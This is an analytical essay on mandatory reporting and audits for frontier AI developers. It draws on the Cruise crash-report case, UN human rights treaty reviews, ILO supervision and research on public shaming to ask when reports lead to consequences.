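# Mandatory reporting and audits for frontier AI: what gives reports consequences

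## How can a report lead to consequences?

Mandatory reporting means that a government requires an organisation to report on its own conduct to an official body, the public or both. Governments have used it for pollution, bank transactions, company accounts and road crashes, and they have agreed by treaty to report on their own human rights records. In the 2020s, several governments extended it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and some also began to require outside audits. Reporting appeals to governments because organisations know things about their products that officials do not. But a report's effect depends mostly on what happens after it is filed, which varies widely.

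The US government's yearly report on dog and cat fur changed almost nothing. Congress banned imports of the fur in 2000 and asked for an annual account of how customs officers enforced the ban. According to The Washington Post's *Unrequired Reading* (2014), the work took at least 15 employees in at least six federal offices, who gathered figures from more than 320 ports of entry. Seven congressional committees received copies, but none reported finding them useful, and nobody on the committees could remember using them. When the House voted to abolish the report, Humane Action (2014), an animal-protection group, objected that it had value for the public.

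On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company that General Motors controlled. The car ran her over, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, required a report within one day and an update on the tenth day. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise filed both but did not mention the dragging in either.

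Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe cars and the company's misrepresentation of safety information among the grounds. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars (Fortune, 2024). In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a further $500,000 criminal fine in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise might have lost its permits for the crash alone, so the suspension is weak evidence about reporting. The two fines are better evidence because they were for the omission, not the crash.

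Customs and Cruise each produced a self-report, a government's or company's account of its own conduct, given to a reviewing body. Cruise's was also an incident report, a self-report about one event that is due within a set time after the event. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies report near misses as well as actual harms.

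In an audit, someone outside the organisation examines it against stated criteria and writes a conclusion. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a US Government Accountability Office audit of bank reporting, followed standards that required the auditors to obtain "sufficient, appropriate evidence" for their findings. An organisation that reports on itself may not have to meet this requirement. Enforcement is an official act that imposes a penalty or an order on someone who breached a duty.

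Laws usually identify frontier developers by training compute, which is the number of calculations used to train a model, and sometimes also by revenue. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor rescinded, initially set its main threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

### The chain from report to consequence

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper by the public administration scholar Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publication alone does not meet this definition, because no particular body has to scrutinise what the actor publishes. Applied to a reporting law, with checking and timing added, the definition becomes a chain of six links.

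The process starts with a duty to report that has a clear trigger. Cruise had to report once it received notice of a specified kind of crash, which left little room to argue that there had been nothing to report. A clear trigger can still be a poor one. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and the Treasury has never adjusted that threshold for inflation since setting it in 1972. GAO calculated that the inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and that adjusting it would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014.

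The report also needs enough detail for a reader to judge the conduct. NHTSA's form required a written description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", and that requirement made Cruise's omission a violation. If the form had required only the date, place and injuries, the same report might have been complete.

Someone also has to be able to check the report. NHTSA discovered the omission by viewing video that it had requested from Cruise. Cruise staff had tried to show the video on a call the morning after the crash, but the part with the dragging did not play. Checking takes legal access to evidence and people who can interpret it. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, cites a Brookings Institution analysis in which Alex Engler writes that many American agencies cannot subpoena code, models and technical documentation,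 and that many could not audit algorithmic systems even if they had this material. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sums up the need for checking as "trust but verify".

A report can lead to consequences only if its recipient reads it and has the power to act. California's motor vehicle department had that power, since it could suspend permits immediately and for as long as it liked. But even a powerful recipient can get too many reports to read. Institutions filed roughly 167 million of the bank reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4 per cent of them through the main government portal. The rest aren't necessarily worthless, since CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* describes tax investigators constantly using a wider family of bank filings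 that includes these. A searchable archive works well for an investigator who already has a suspect, but badly for a warning about a dangerous AI model, which somebody has to read when it arrives. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient of such warnings needs secure handling of the information, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence.

The author of a bad, false or missing report has to face consequences. In the 1990s David Rust, an official at the US Agriculture Department, wrote a careful report to Congress on how his sub-agency served the public, and got no response. The next year he sent no report, and again heard nothing. By contrast, Cruise faced a statute that counts each day of non-compliance as a separate violation. The law has to penalise missing and false reports as well as misconduct, because companies have a reason to admit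 less if they are penalised only for what they admit.

Finally, the matter should come up again on a fixed date. NHTSA's order required Cruise to report every 90 days on its software updates, its known traffic violations and the benchmarks by which it judged its own safety. Cruise also had to meet the regulator quarterly and file a final report before the two-year term ended. This sequence of report, review, findings, follow-up and next report is a reporting cycle. The fur report also had a yearly date, so a fixed date does little when the other links are missing.

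### Penalty, outside pressure and learning

A report can lead to an official penalty, to pressure from outsiders such as voters, courts, investors and customers, or to learning inside the organisation that wrote it.

Official penalties, such as Cruise's fines and suspension, are the easiest consequences to observe. The body that reviews a report need not be the one that imposes the penalty. Bovens points out that ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot enforce their own recommendations. Instead, parliament puts pressure on a minister, who puts pressure on the agency. A reviewer with weak legal powers may therefore be more effective than those powers suggest if a more powerful institution backs it.

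Outside pressure takes more steps. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) describe a cycle in which a rule compels disclosure, new information appears, users take it in and change what they do, and the discloser notices and responds. Their best example is Los Angeles County, which from 1997 made restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Early research found that A-grade restaurants gained revenue and C-grade ones lost it, that hygiene improved, and that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell. Diners saw the grade when choosing where to eat, and managers could see the effect on their revenue.

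Disclosure of hospital errors failed at several points in the same cycle. Telling an error from an unavoidable bad outcome took expert investigation, and records were scattered across county courthouses. Most patients ignored the report cards and relied on their doctors, family and friends, and many had little choice of hospital anyway. A frontier developer's safety framework is its published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. Few customers could judge one, so it seems closer to the hospital case than to the letter grade in a restaurant window. Specialist intermediaries might help customers judge these frameworks, much as environmental groups turned raw pollution data into rankings of factories.

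Learning is harder to see from outside. Bovens argues that administrators who regularly account for their work have to face information about their own performance, and that others in similar positions learn what works because the process is public. Kolt and colleagues expect that AI developers could similarly revise their own safety practices after reading about a risk that another company had found. In a small example, Cruise reviewed its past crash reports, found four more that needed further detail, and amended them. Cruise did this while settling with a regulator, so we can't tell from this case whether it would have learned as much without the prospect of a penalty.

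### Is a report without sanctions empty?

People who study reporting tend to start from one of two positions. The sceptical position is that a self-report without sanctions is empty, because the reporter controls the facts, knows that nothing follows from a bad record, and writes accordingly. Bovens argues on conceptual grounds that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from "non-committal provision of information". *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the *California Law Review*, makes an empirical version of the argument. It reviews case studies of environmental rules that force organisations to produce information, and finds that such rules often fail to change behaviour. It attributes little of the change that did occur to persuasion or economic pressure, and finds the most promise in rules that work through legal mechanisms.

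The opposing view is that regular review changes conduct even when the reviewer has no power to order anything. Officials who know that experts will question them have to collect figures, decide who is responsible for a problem and prepare an answer. Campaigners and opposition politicians gain an official document to quote. Companies sometimes act before the information is published. Fung and colleagues note that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their emissions figures first became public. They also warn that some of the later reductions were only changes in estimating techniques or definitions, and that some firms may have switched to unlisted and perhaps more toxic chemicals. Ombudsmen can be very effective at securing redress, though many have no formal power to sanction.

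These positions are closer than they sound, because Bovens counts bad publicity and a ruined career as consequences and requires only that consequences be possible. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone outside the government has something the reporter wants and would withhold it over a bad report. Restaurant customers clearly do, but it is much less obvious who does in the case of a state that reports on its prisons or an AI company that reports on its own safety tests.

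### States and companies

Much of the evidence on regular self-reporting comes from UN human rights treaties. Under these treaties, states report to treaty bodies, which are committees of independent experts that review how each state carries out a treaty. Applying this evidence to AI companies means allowing for several differences.

States consent to treaties and can leave them, but domestic law binds a company whether or not it agrees, and the company can be fined by a regulator or charged by a prosecutor. Reporting by companies might therefore work even where treaty reporting failed for lack of sanctions. It also might not work where treaty reporting succeeded, if that success depended on elections or domestic opposition, which a company doesn't have.

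Governments can loosen or remove domestic reporting duties. A GAO review found that in March 2025 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit exempted about 99 per cent of the entities that had previously had to report who owned them. In May 2026 the US securities regulator proposed letting listed companies report half-yearly instead of quarterly, and rescinding climate disclosure rules it had adopted two years earlier (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). A company cannot withdraw from a law as a state can withdraw from a treaty, but it can lobby the government to lift the law's requirements.

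Frontier AI also has far fewer reporters than the most widely ratified treaties. Those treaties cover nearly 200, enough for researchers to compare states that reported with similar states that did not. When Bommasani and colleagues listed notable frontier models in March 2025, they named eight developers. Evidence about so few companies will consist mostly of individual cases, and one unusual company can skew the findings. However, a regulator that receives only eight reports should be able to read them all.

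Speed is another problem, because treaty cycles take years. The March 2025 list included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, and both companies had released successors before the end of that summer. A review on a four-year cycle would mostly cover systems that their developers had already replaced. Domestic regulators can work faster. For example, NHTSA had Cruise report every 90 days and could shorten the interval to 60.

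## Does reporting to UN treaty bodies change what governments do?

Each of the UN's nine core human rights treaties has its own committee, called a treaty body. These committees cannot punish anyone, so they are a good test of whether review works without penalties. The first systematic test used the Convention against Torture, a 1984 treaty that 162 states had joined by the end of 2017. Torture is hard to influence because it happens in closed places, police officers and guards may commit it without orders from above, and governments that allow it often think it works.

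### One cycle under the Convention against Torture

A state that joins the Convention against Torture must submit its first report to the Committee against Torture within a year, and further reports at least every four years. According to *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019), these reports cover new laws, statistics on torture allegations, details of investigations and prosecutions, and often prison conditions, including the food and the size of the cells. Argentina's 2002 report, for example, broke down disciplinary investigations by province and outcome.

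Before the review, the committee may send the government a list of written questions, called a list of issues. In a newer, simplified procedure, the committee sends its questions before the government writes a report, and the answers count as the report. This saves the government work and makes it harder to fill a report with material the committee did not request.

Outside groups can send the committee shadow reports, which supplement or contradict the official one. Campaigning organisations write most of them, and some come from national human rights institutions, which are official bodies that in most countries are independent of the government. After Ecuador reported in 2009, a local foundation for victims of violence gave an account of ill-treatment in detention that did not match the government's, and the committee included the discrepancy in its findings.

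The government then sends a delegation to Geneva for a public dialogue, usually two or three sessions of three hours each. The UN webcasts these sessions, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Human Rights Bodies' Hearings & Sessions* (2026). Committee members acting as country rapporteurs point out gaps in the report, identify conflicts between national law and the treaty, and ask about earlier recommendations on which they see no progress. Officials answer on the spot or promise to reply in writing.

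Afterwards the committee publishes concluding observations, its written findings and recommendations for that state. This practice spread only after the Cold War ended. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020) describes how a Soviet-led bloc of committee members prevented treaty bodies from passing judgement on individual states throughout the 1980s.

Between reports, the committee can ask what the government has done about the most urgent recommendations. Treaty bodies have few staff for this, and the committee on children's rights stopped its follow-up for lack of resources. The state's next report should respond to the committee's last concluding observations.

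The committee cannot fine a state, free a prisoner or change a law. It cannot force a government to submit a report or attend its review, and most commentators agree that its recommendations are not legally binding. It also has no loans or trade benefits to withhold. Its members are unpaid, and almost half of the people states had elected to treaty bodies by 2000 had been government employees. When diplomats drafted the UN convention on racial discrimination in the 1960s, Sweden, the Netherlands and France thought state reporting would be meaningless unless individuals could also bring complaints. That convention and the torture convention both allow such complaints, but only against states that have agreed to accept them.

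### Repeated reviews and better scores

Creamer and Simmons (2019) collected the reporting records of 154 members of the torture convention from 1988 to 2014. Fifty-three of those members had completed at least three full cycles of report and review.

To measure how states treated people, the authors used scores developed by the political scientist Christopher Fariss. Zero is the average level of protection across all countries and years, and each unit is one standard deviation. The scores combine evidence on several abuses, including killings by officials, disappearances and arbitrary detention, so they do not isolate torture. They also adjust for changes in monitoring standards. If human rights monitors have become stricter over the decades, an unadjusted record can look flat while conduct improves.

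Average scores rose in every group of states. States that never reported started with better scores than the rest, but the states that reported overtook them. This is at most suggestive evidence that reporting changes what governments do, because states that report also differ from those that don't in wealth, politics and much else.

The usual remedy, controlling for such differences in a regression, creates a new problem here. Suppose a state's 2005 record affects whether it goes to review in 2006 and is itself partly the result of a review in 2001. Controlling for the 2005 record would remove some of the 2001 review's effect from the estimate, but leaving it out would attribute to the 2006 review an improvement that happened before it.

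Creamer and Simmons therefore used a marginal structural model. They first estimated how likely each state was to undergo review in each year, based on its wealth, population, degree of democracy, past rights score, treaty commitments and review history, on whether it had a national human rights institution, and on how many states in its region reported. They then gave more weight to cases that were unlikely under this estimate. In simplified form, a state that went to review when it had a 20 per cent chance of doing so counts five times, and one with an 80 per cent chance counts 1.25 times. After weighting, reviewed and unreviewed states should be similar on every factor in the model. Finally, they compared the two groups' rights scores two years later.

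A single review had an estimated effect of 0.150 units, which was barely distinguishable from zero, and indistinguishable from it in some versions of the model. The effect of repeated reviews was clearer. Each additional cycle was associated with a score about 0.235 units higher, significant at the 1 per cent level.

The paper calls this improvement modest, but its comparisons make it look large. Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when President Kirchner purged the military and police leadership. Ukraine's rose by 0.185 over the same period, after the Orange Revolution. If the effects of reviews added up, a state with four more reviews than an otherwise similar one would score almost one standard deviation higher. A few days of questions in Geneva seem unlikely to do that much, even with the preparation and publicity around them, so some of the estimate probably reflects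 other differences between the states.

*The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights* (2018) found a similar pattern for the UN convention on discrimination against women, where repeated dialogue with the committee was associated with less discrimination. This is reassuring because the second treaty covers different subject matter and involves different campaign groups. But the same two people produced both studies, so a replication by other researchers would be more useful than a study of a third treaty.

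### How a review could reach a police station

In their 2020 article, Creamer and Simmons propose four ways in which reporting could improve government conduct: elite socialisation, learning, domestic mobilisation and the development of law. They looked for evidence that the conditions for each exist under four treaties, which cover civil and political rights, discrimination against women, torture, and children's rights. They say they did not test whether any of the four causes better outcomes.

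Elite socialisation means that officials gradually adopt the norms of the experts who question them, partly through persuasion and partly because they want to be respected. To look for signs of this, the authors read every state report under the four treaties, up to 2011 for torture and 2014 for the others. They scored each report's quality by how far the government admitted shortcomings and set out measures to address them. They also scored every report after a state's first for responsiveness, or how well it engaged with the committee's previous concluding observations. Both scores rose over time, although the improvement in quality was less sustained in recent reports on children's rights and on civil and political rights.

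In April 2020 the journal corrected three figures in Creamer and Simmons, on quality, responsiveness and the use of statistics, because they contained production errors. It replaced the figures online, but the correction notice gives no detail about the errors, so anyone with an early copy should check it against the corrected version.

Better reports are also weak evidence of socialisation, because an official who has learned what the committee likes to read could write a candid, responsive report even if nothing had changed in the prisons. The authors call the trend indirect evidence, which seems right.

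Learning is more practical, because a government may agree that torture is wrong and still not know which kinds of police training or detention rules reduce it. Committee members pass on what they have seen elsewhere. One told Chile that Argentina had begun to prosecute human traffickers under its money-laundering laws, and one told Colombia to consider electronic bracelets as an alternative to pre-trial detention. Latin American delegations usually include people from the ministries that would have to act, and sometimes police chiefs, judges and senators.

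Preparing a report can also force a government to collect statistics. In 1990 fewer than 10 per cent of reports on civil and political rights contained relevant statistics, and the share rose clearly between about 1995 and 2005. Creamer and Simmons could not check whether the numbers were accurate. They also cite a less encouraging study by Jasper Krommendijk, who interviewed officials in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland and concluded that the officials were generally unwilling to learn much from the reporting process.

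Domestic mobilisation has the most evidence behind it. In the 2019 study, Creamer and Simmons found that the torture committee typically received more than five shadow reports for each state report between 2007 and 2014. Domestic groups sent more of these than international groups in all but two of those years. Groups wrote more when a government's record was worse, whether or not its own report was evasive. But local groups were much more reluctant to write about governments that tortured systematically, so this outside check is weakest where it is most needed.

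In the study's search of the three largest newspapers in each of 15 Latin American countries, coverage of the committee rose sharply in the year of a review and stayed somewhat higher the year after. In Venezuela, where reporting had been patchy, the press almost ignored the committee until 2014, when it published 25 articles on that year's review. The totals are small, however. The Argentine papers published some 15 articles over more than a decade, and coverage was much lighter in Brazil, Peru and Bolivia than in Mexico. The increase shows that journalists noticed the reviews, but a handful of articles a year would not put much pressure on a government by itself.

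Parliamentary debates show more clearly how a recommendation gets used. In May 2009 the committee's first recommendation to Chile was to bring its legal definition of torture into line with the convention, a point Chilean groups had raised in their shadow report. President Bachelet sent a bill to Congress that September and said she meant to comply, but it did not pass the lower house. Ten left-wing deputies introduced another in 2014, again citing the committee, and it became law in 2016. Before it passed, senators removed an article that would have ruled out amnesties, pardons and time limits for torture. Chile also kept its amnesty laws, which the committee had criticised.

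Argentina acted more slowly. In 2004 the committee recommended a national body with power to inspect prisons and investigate alleged torture, but little happened for eight years. In 2012 a UN torture-prevention subcommittee visited, and a senator urged colleagues to quickly pass the law creating the body because the subcommittee would come back. Congress passed it that year. In Mexico, legislators arguing for reform cited the committee's 2012 criticisms for several years, and a much stronger torture law followed in 2017.

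In each country somebody already wanted the change, and the committee gave them an authoritative document to cite against opponents. Creamer and Simmons do not claim that the committee caused these laws. They chose Latin America because its elections, active campaign groups and relatively free press made the theory plausible there. The examples from the three parliaments show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it does.

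In the last of the four mechanisms, judges on regional human rights courts cite concluding observations when they interpret the law. Creamer and Simmons found such citations by searching the case law of the European and Inter-American courts. In a case about the deaths of 107 suspected gang members in a Honduran prison, the Inter-American Court ordered reparations that included recommendations from three treaty bodies to change or repeal a criminal offence. A state can ignore a committee's recommendation without legal consequences, but a court can order the state to follow it. Compliance with regional courts is uneven, so this mechanism works mainly in states that have accepted a court's jurisdiction and tend to obey its rulings.

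### Do willing states simply report more?

Sceptics start from the fact that a government gives up very little by joining a human rights treaty. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared the records of 166 countries over almost four decades. After she allowed for other influences, countries that had ratified treaties were often no better than expected, and some were worse. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui described ratification as an empty promise. They argued that governments sign for appearances and that, because nobody enforces the treaty, signing may even give them cover to go on as before. But they also found that links with international civil society were associated with better conduct.

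This argument also applies to reporting. A repressive government can send a delegation to Geneva every four years, accept some criticism and present its attendance as proof of good faith. Earlier work by Creamer and Simmons gives this some support. They found that autocracies were about as likely as democracies to report to the torture committee, but that their reports admitted much less. Newly democratic governments were the least likely to report but wrote unusually good reports when they did, so ranking states by whether they reported would put some of them in the wrong order.

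The two sides partly measured different things, though. Hathaway tested whether joining a treaty improves a state's conduct. Creamer and Simmons looked only at states that had already joined and tested whether repeated review improves their conduct. Review could therefore do some good even if ratification does nothing on average. The results also depend on how conduct is scored. Fariss found a positive relationship between ratification and conduct after adjusting for changing standards, so part of the older pessimism may come from using unadjusted records.

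The more serious objection to the 2019 result is selection. A government that wants to reduce torture may go to every review and also retrain its police, so the reviews would appear to reduce torture even if they had no effect.

Creamer and Simmons respond that states that reported did not have better records to begin with. Their model also controls for many indicators of capacity and commitment, including whether a government had agreed to let individuals complain to the committee. They also calculated how large a hidden advantage among reviewed states would have to be to undermine the finding. An advantage of 0.1 units would make the result statistically insignificant at the usual 5 per cent level, but at the looser 10 per cent level it would remain significant with an advantage of 0.16.

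The authors conclude that hidden differences are unlikely to change their findings much. This seems too confident. A gap of 0.1 is a little over two-fifths of the estimated effect (the article says less than a third) and about half of Ukraine's improvement after the Orange Revolution. Governments that keep returning to Geneva could plausibly differ from the others by that much in their willingness to reform. Political will also changes from one government to the next, and slow-moving measures such as treaty commitments will miss much of that change.

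So the evidence doesn't prove that review causes the improvement, or that it does so through domestic mobilisation. Repeated review probably helps somewhat in countries where campaigners and opposition politicians can safely use its findings. There is much less reason to expect this in stable autocracies, where Creamer and Simmons themselves think the risk of repression tends to outweigh the benefits of mobilising.

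### Late reports and cancelled sessions

If the benefit comes from repeated reporting, states have to keep reporting, and many don't. At the end of 2017, 25 of the torture convention's 162 members had never submitted their first report, and Somalia's was 26 years late. Another 37 members had at least one later report overdue. Together, the two groups made up 38 per cent of the membership.

Geneva Academy's *Treaty Bodies, States and NGOs Discuss the Last Report* (2020) put the number of overdue reports across all the treaties at 569, with fewer than 20 per cent of states up to date. Another 183 reports had been submitted and were waiting for review. The system could keep going only because so many states failed to report. The committees would have needed about 70 weeks to review the submitted reports, and another 219 weeks if all the overdue ones had come in.

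The backlog has since grown by almost three-quarters, to 316 state reports awaiting review on 30 June 2025, according to UN figures. The UN then cancelled the third round of treaty-body sessions for 2025 for lack of cash. One committee that lost its August 2025 session met online with volunteer interpreters to discuss a draft recommendation, according to the record of the June 2026 *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies*. ISHR, a Geneva organisation that supports human rights campaigners, says one treaty body has a backlog of 54 reports and a delay of nearly five years, with more than 30 member states still waiting for their first review.

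A delay of five years is longer than the torture convention's whole reporting period. By the time the committee asks its questions, the government that wrote the report may have left office, and the report's statistics will be out of date. Child Rights Connect's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026), a joint statement to the June 2026 meeting from organisations including Amnesty International, warned that the crisis was reducing outside groups' opportunities to take part. Those groups supply much of the information that lets a committee challenge a government, so the damage is probably greater than the loss of meeting time alone would suggest.

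The committees have tried to adapt. In March 2026 the committee on disability rights began piloting a fast track for first reports from the poorest countries and small island states, scheduling the dialogue as soon as the report arrives. According to a United Nations report on the system, the chairs of the treaty bodies have also considered a predictable eight-year calendar of reviews. A fixed calendar would make it harder for a state to drop out unnoticed. But eight years is twice the longest interval the torture convention allows between reports, and the evidence that reporting works is about frequent contact.

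The cancellations could at least be useful to researchers. They postpone reviews for reasons unrelated to any state's record, so comparing states whose reviews were postponed with states reviewed on time would largely avoid the selection problem.

A state that never reports faces few consequences. The torture committee has begun to review such states without a report, and some treaty bodies now consider shadow reports on them. This removes part of the advantage of not reporting, since the government is criticised anyway, without having given its own account. Other governments will also question it in the Universal Periodic Review, which, according to UPR Info (2026), covers all states whatever treaties they have ratified. Beyond that, nobody can impose a penalty for the missing report, so a government that expects a hostile review can reasonably decide that taking part would do it more harm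 than staying away.

### The International Labour Organization's alternative

The International Labour Organization (ILO) has a much older reporting system that deals with the shortage of time differently. Creamer and Simmons cite the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, which required ILO members to report every year on how they were carrying out the labour conventions they had joined. Governments now report less often on each convention. A committee of independent legal experts reads the reports and publishes its comments without calling each government in for questioning.

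After the experts' review, a committee of governments, employers and trade unions at the ILO's annual conference picks about two dozen cases from the experts' findings and publicly calls on those governments to explain themselves. A government's case can come up at any annual conference, so one with a poor record cannot count on avoiding questions for several years until its next scheduled review. The questioners include national unions and employers, who know the country's workplaces and will still be there after the conference. UN treaty bodies, by contrast, rely on such groups choosing to send them shadow reports.

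The selection of cases can fail because the employers and unions have to agree on the list. In 2012 they disagreed about whether an ILO convention protects the right to strike, and the conference committee examined no cases that year.

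## When does public shaming change behaviour?

Naming and shaming means publicly identifying a violator so that others will pressure it. UN treaty bodies do this mildly when they publish findings on a state. Campaign groups, newspapers and other governments do it without a formal review, and they choose whom to criticise and when. That choice makes the effects hard to measure, because critics may pick countries where abuse is already getting worse. Some research on companies avoids this problem by studying the few regulators that have publicised violations according to fixed rules.

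### Governments in the spotlight

Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) was the first global statistical test of public shaming, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. It tracked criticism from three sources: Amnesty International, the UN Commission on Human Rights, and the magazines Newsweek and The Economist, counted together. Each country's score for a year was the number of these sources that had criticised it.

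She then rated the government's behaviour in the following year on two scales. One, from 0 to 8, measured political terror, which covers killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. The other, from 0 to 6, measured abuses of political rights, such as rigged elections. She controlled for each country's earlier abuses, wealth, population, wars, treaty commitments and degree of democracy.

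Countries that Amnesty criticised more tended to have slightly more terror the next year. When Hafner-Burton separated the types of terror, each additional source of criticism was associated with a rise of 0.047 in torture and 0.029 in disappearances, on scales from 0 to 2. Both increases are small. A country that all three sources criticised would score only about 0.14 higher on torture than a similar country that none criticised.

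Political rights improved instead, although in the main results the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement was clearer in some other tests, including one of political rights three years later.

Hafner-Burton suggests two reasons for the difference. A president can call an election or sign a law, but may have little control over what police officers and prison guards do. Some leaders may also use violence to cancel out the reforms they make under pressure. In Zimbabwe's 2008 election, Robert Mugabe's supporters beat and tortured the opposition leader, Morgan Tsvangirai, and persecuted his followers until he withdrew. An observer who checked only whether the country had held an election would have missed the violence.

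The study gives good reason to doubt that publicity reliably reduces torture. It is weaker evidence that publicity causes torture, because the attention a country receives doesn't depend only on how severe its abuse is. Eleven countries had the worst possible terror score in 2000, but only three of them were among Amnesty's ten main targets, which also included the United Kingdom and the United States. If campaigners criticise a government when they expect a crackdown, abuse will rise after their criticism even if the criticism has no effect.

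To deal with this, Hafner-Burton used factors that should affect how much criticism a country attracts without directly affecting its abuses. For terror, these were the size of the country's armed forces and how often it missed votes at the UN. They predicted criticism only weakly, and the resulting estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The size of an army could also affect repression directly, so it may not meet the method's requirement. Hafner-Burton advises particular caution with these results on terror.

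Another weakness of her terror scores is that they come from US State Department reports. The State Department may simply know about more of a country's torture after campaigners and journalists have investigated it.

### Where criticism seems to help

Krain (2012), in *J'Accuse!*, studied genocides and politicides (mass killings of political opponents) already under way between 1976 and 2008, and reached a more hopeful result. Criticism by Amnesty, the Western media and the UN commission was followed by less severe killing.

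This is compatible with Hafner-Burton's findings. A government that organises mass killing through its own forces can order them to kill fewer people, but a government whose local police beat suspects may not be able to stop them. The effect of shaming may be small, though. Peace Science Digest summarises another study in which one Amnesty report raised the chance of a politicide becoming less severe from 63 to 66.5 per cent. That study found no benefit when the killers chose their victims by identity.

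*Shaming and Blaming* (Murdie and Davis, 2012) tested whether campaigners need allies to change a government's behaviour. It used Reuters reports to record when international human rights organisations publicly criticised governments. The data covered roughly 130 states between 1992 and 2004, according to OpenGlobalRights' summary of the study.

Criticism from these organisations improved a government's conduct only where the country had many rights groups of its own, or where other states, intergovernmental bodies or prominent outsiders also criticised the government. The effect was larger when both conditions held. Outside pressure mattered more than domestic groups, and it seemed to work even in countries that had none. This is encouraging for people trying to influence closed regimes, because in Creamer and Simmons's account, treaty reviews work largely through campaigners inside the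 country.

It is less clear that outside pressure caused the improvement. Other governments may join campaigners in criticising a regime when they think it is about to give way, which would make the campaigners' criticism look more effective than it was.

The studies also disagree about which governments respond. Hendrix and Wong (2012) found that shaming was associated with better conduct in autocracies, but with no change or worse conduct in democracies and in regimes that mix the two. Hafner-Burton had also found no advantage for democracies, but found no clear benefit in autocracies. Shaming may work better in autocracies because an Amnesty report adds more information where the press is censored than where newspapers have already covered the abuse.

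Whether public shaming appears to help or harm can depend on the statistical method. *Human Rights “Naming & Shaming” and Civil War Violence* (2012) found that UN criticism seemed to reduce violence in civil wars, but the estimated effect reversed when the analysis tried to correct for how the UN chose its targets. A review by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum found mixed results on preventing mass atrocities and little evidence about which conditions matter. Snyder (2019) argues that social science offers at best tenuous support for a strategy based on shaming. That is a fair description of criticism in general, but the effect depends heavily on who is criticising and what they can withhold from the target.

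### Friends, rivals and lost aid

The political scientist Rochelle Terman found that shaming often backfired when she worked for an organisation that campaigned for women's rights in Muslim-majority countries. In an interview with UChicago News, she attributes this to the relationship between the critic and the target. A rival has little to lose by criticising, and the target can easily dismiss the criticism as an attempt to smear the country. The criticism can also make voters more nationalistic, so that a leader gains by defying it and looks weak by giving in.

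Terman gives an example in Public Seminar. In 2014 the US senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China responded by suggesting that the American embassy's address in Beijing become "Snowden Street", after the man who leaked US surveillance secrets.

Criticism from an ally is more believable because the ally has something to lose. The United States was reluctant to condemn Saudi Arabia over the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, and Saudi Arabia threatened economic retaliation. Because of such risks, governments mostly criticise their rivals, which are the least likely to listen. Terman later found that rivals also tend to pick the subjects that most threaten a regime's legitimacy, which makes it even harder for the regime to concede.

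Terman and Voeten tested this argument on 41,066 recommendations from the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments question each other about human rights. Governments accepted 96 per cent of the mildest recommendations, which offered praise or asked for very little, but 56 per cent of those that asked them to change their behaviour. Allies usually ask for less, so a simple comparison would exaggerate their influence. Terman and Voeten therefore compared recommendations of similar severity on similar subjects, and found that governments accepted a larger share of those from strategic partners.

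However, a government that accepts a recommendation has only promised to act on it. Terman and Voeten cite a count by UPR Info in which governments had at least partly carried out 48 per cent of the recommendations they accepted two and a half years later, compared with 19 per cent of those they had not accepted. Some of that gap must come from governments accepting what they already planned to do.

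UN condemnation can also cost a government money. In *The Cost of Shame*, Lebovic and Voeten (2009) found that countries condemned by the UN Commission on Human Rights later received substantially less lending from multilateral bodies, especially the World Bank. Aid from individual governments did not fall overall. Their explanation, as Terman and Voeten describe it, is that a condemnation showed that a country had a poor record and too few friends to block the vote. Lenders could treat the vote as a sign that few powerful states would object to cuts in lending.

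A later study of the commission's successor, *UN Human Rights Shaming and Foreign Aid Allocation* (2021), found that Western donors sent more of their aid through non-governmental organisations after the UN criticised a country, but did not punish its leaders by cutting direct aid to the government. UN criticism therefore poses a limited threat to a government's budget, much weaker than the threat from the Financial Action Task Force's public lists, which can affect a whole country's access to banks.

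### Grades for whole countries

The US State Department's annual Trafficking in Persons Report grades governments on their efforts against human trafficking and puts them in tiers, with a watch list just above the lowest. The first edition, in 2001, graded 82 countries. A government in the lowest tier can lose some kinds of American aid, although the president can waive the penalty and often does.

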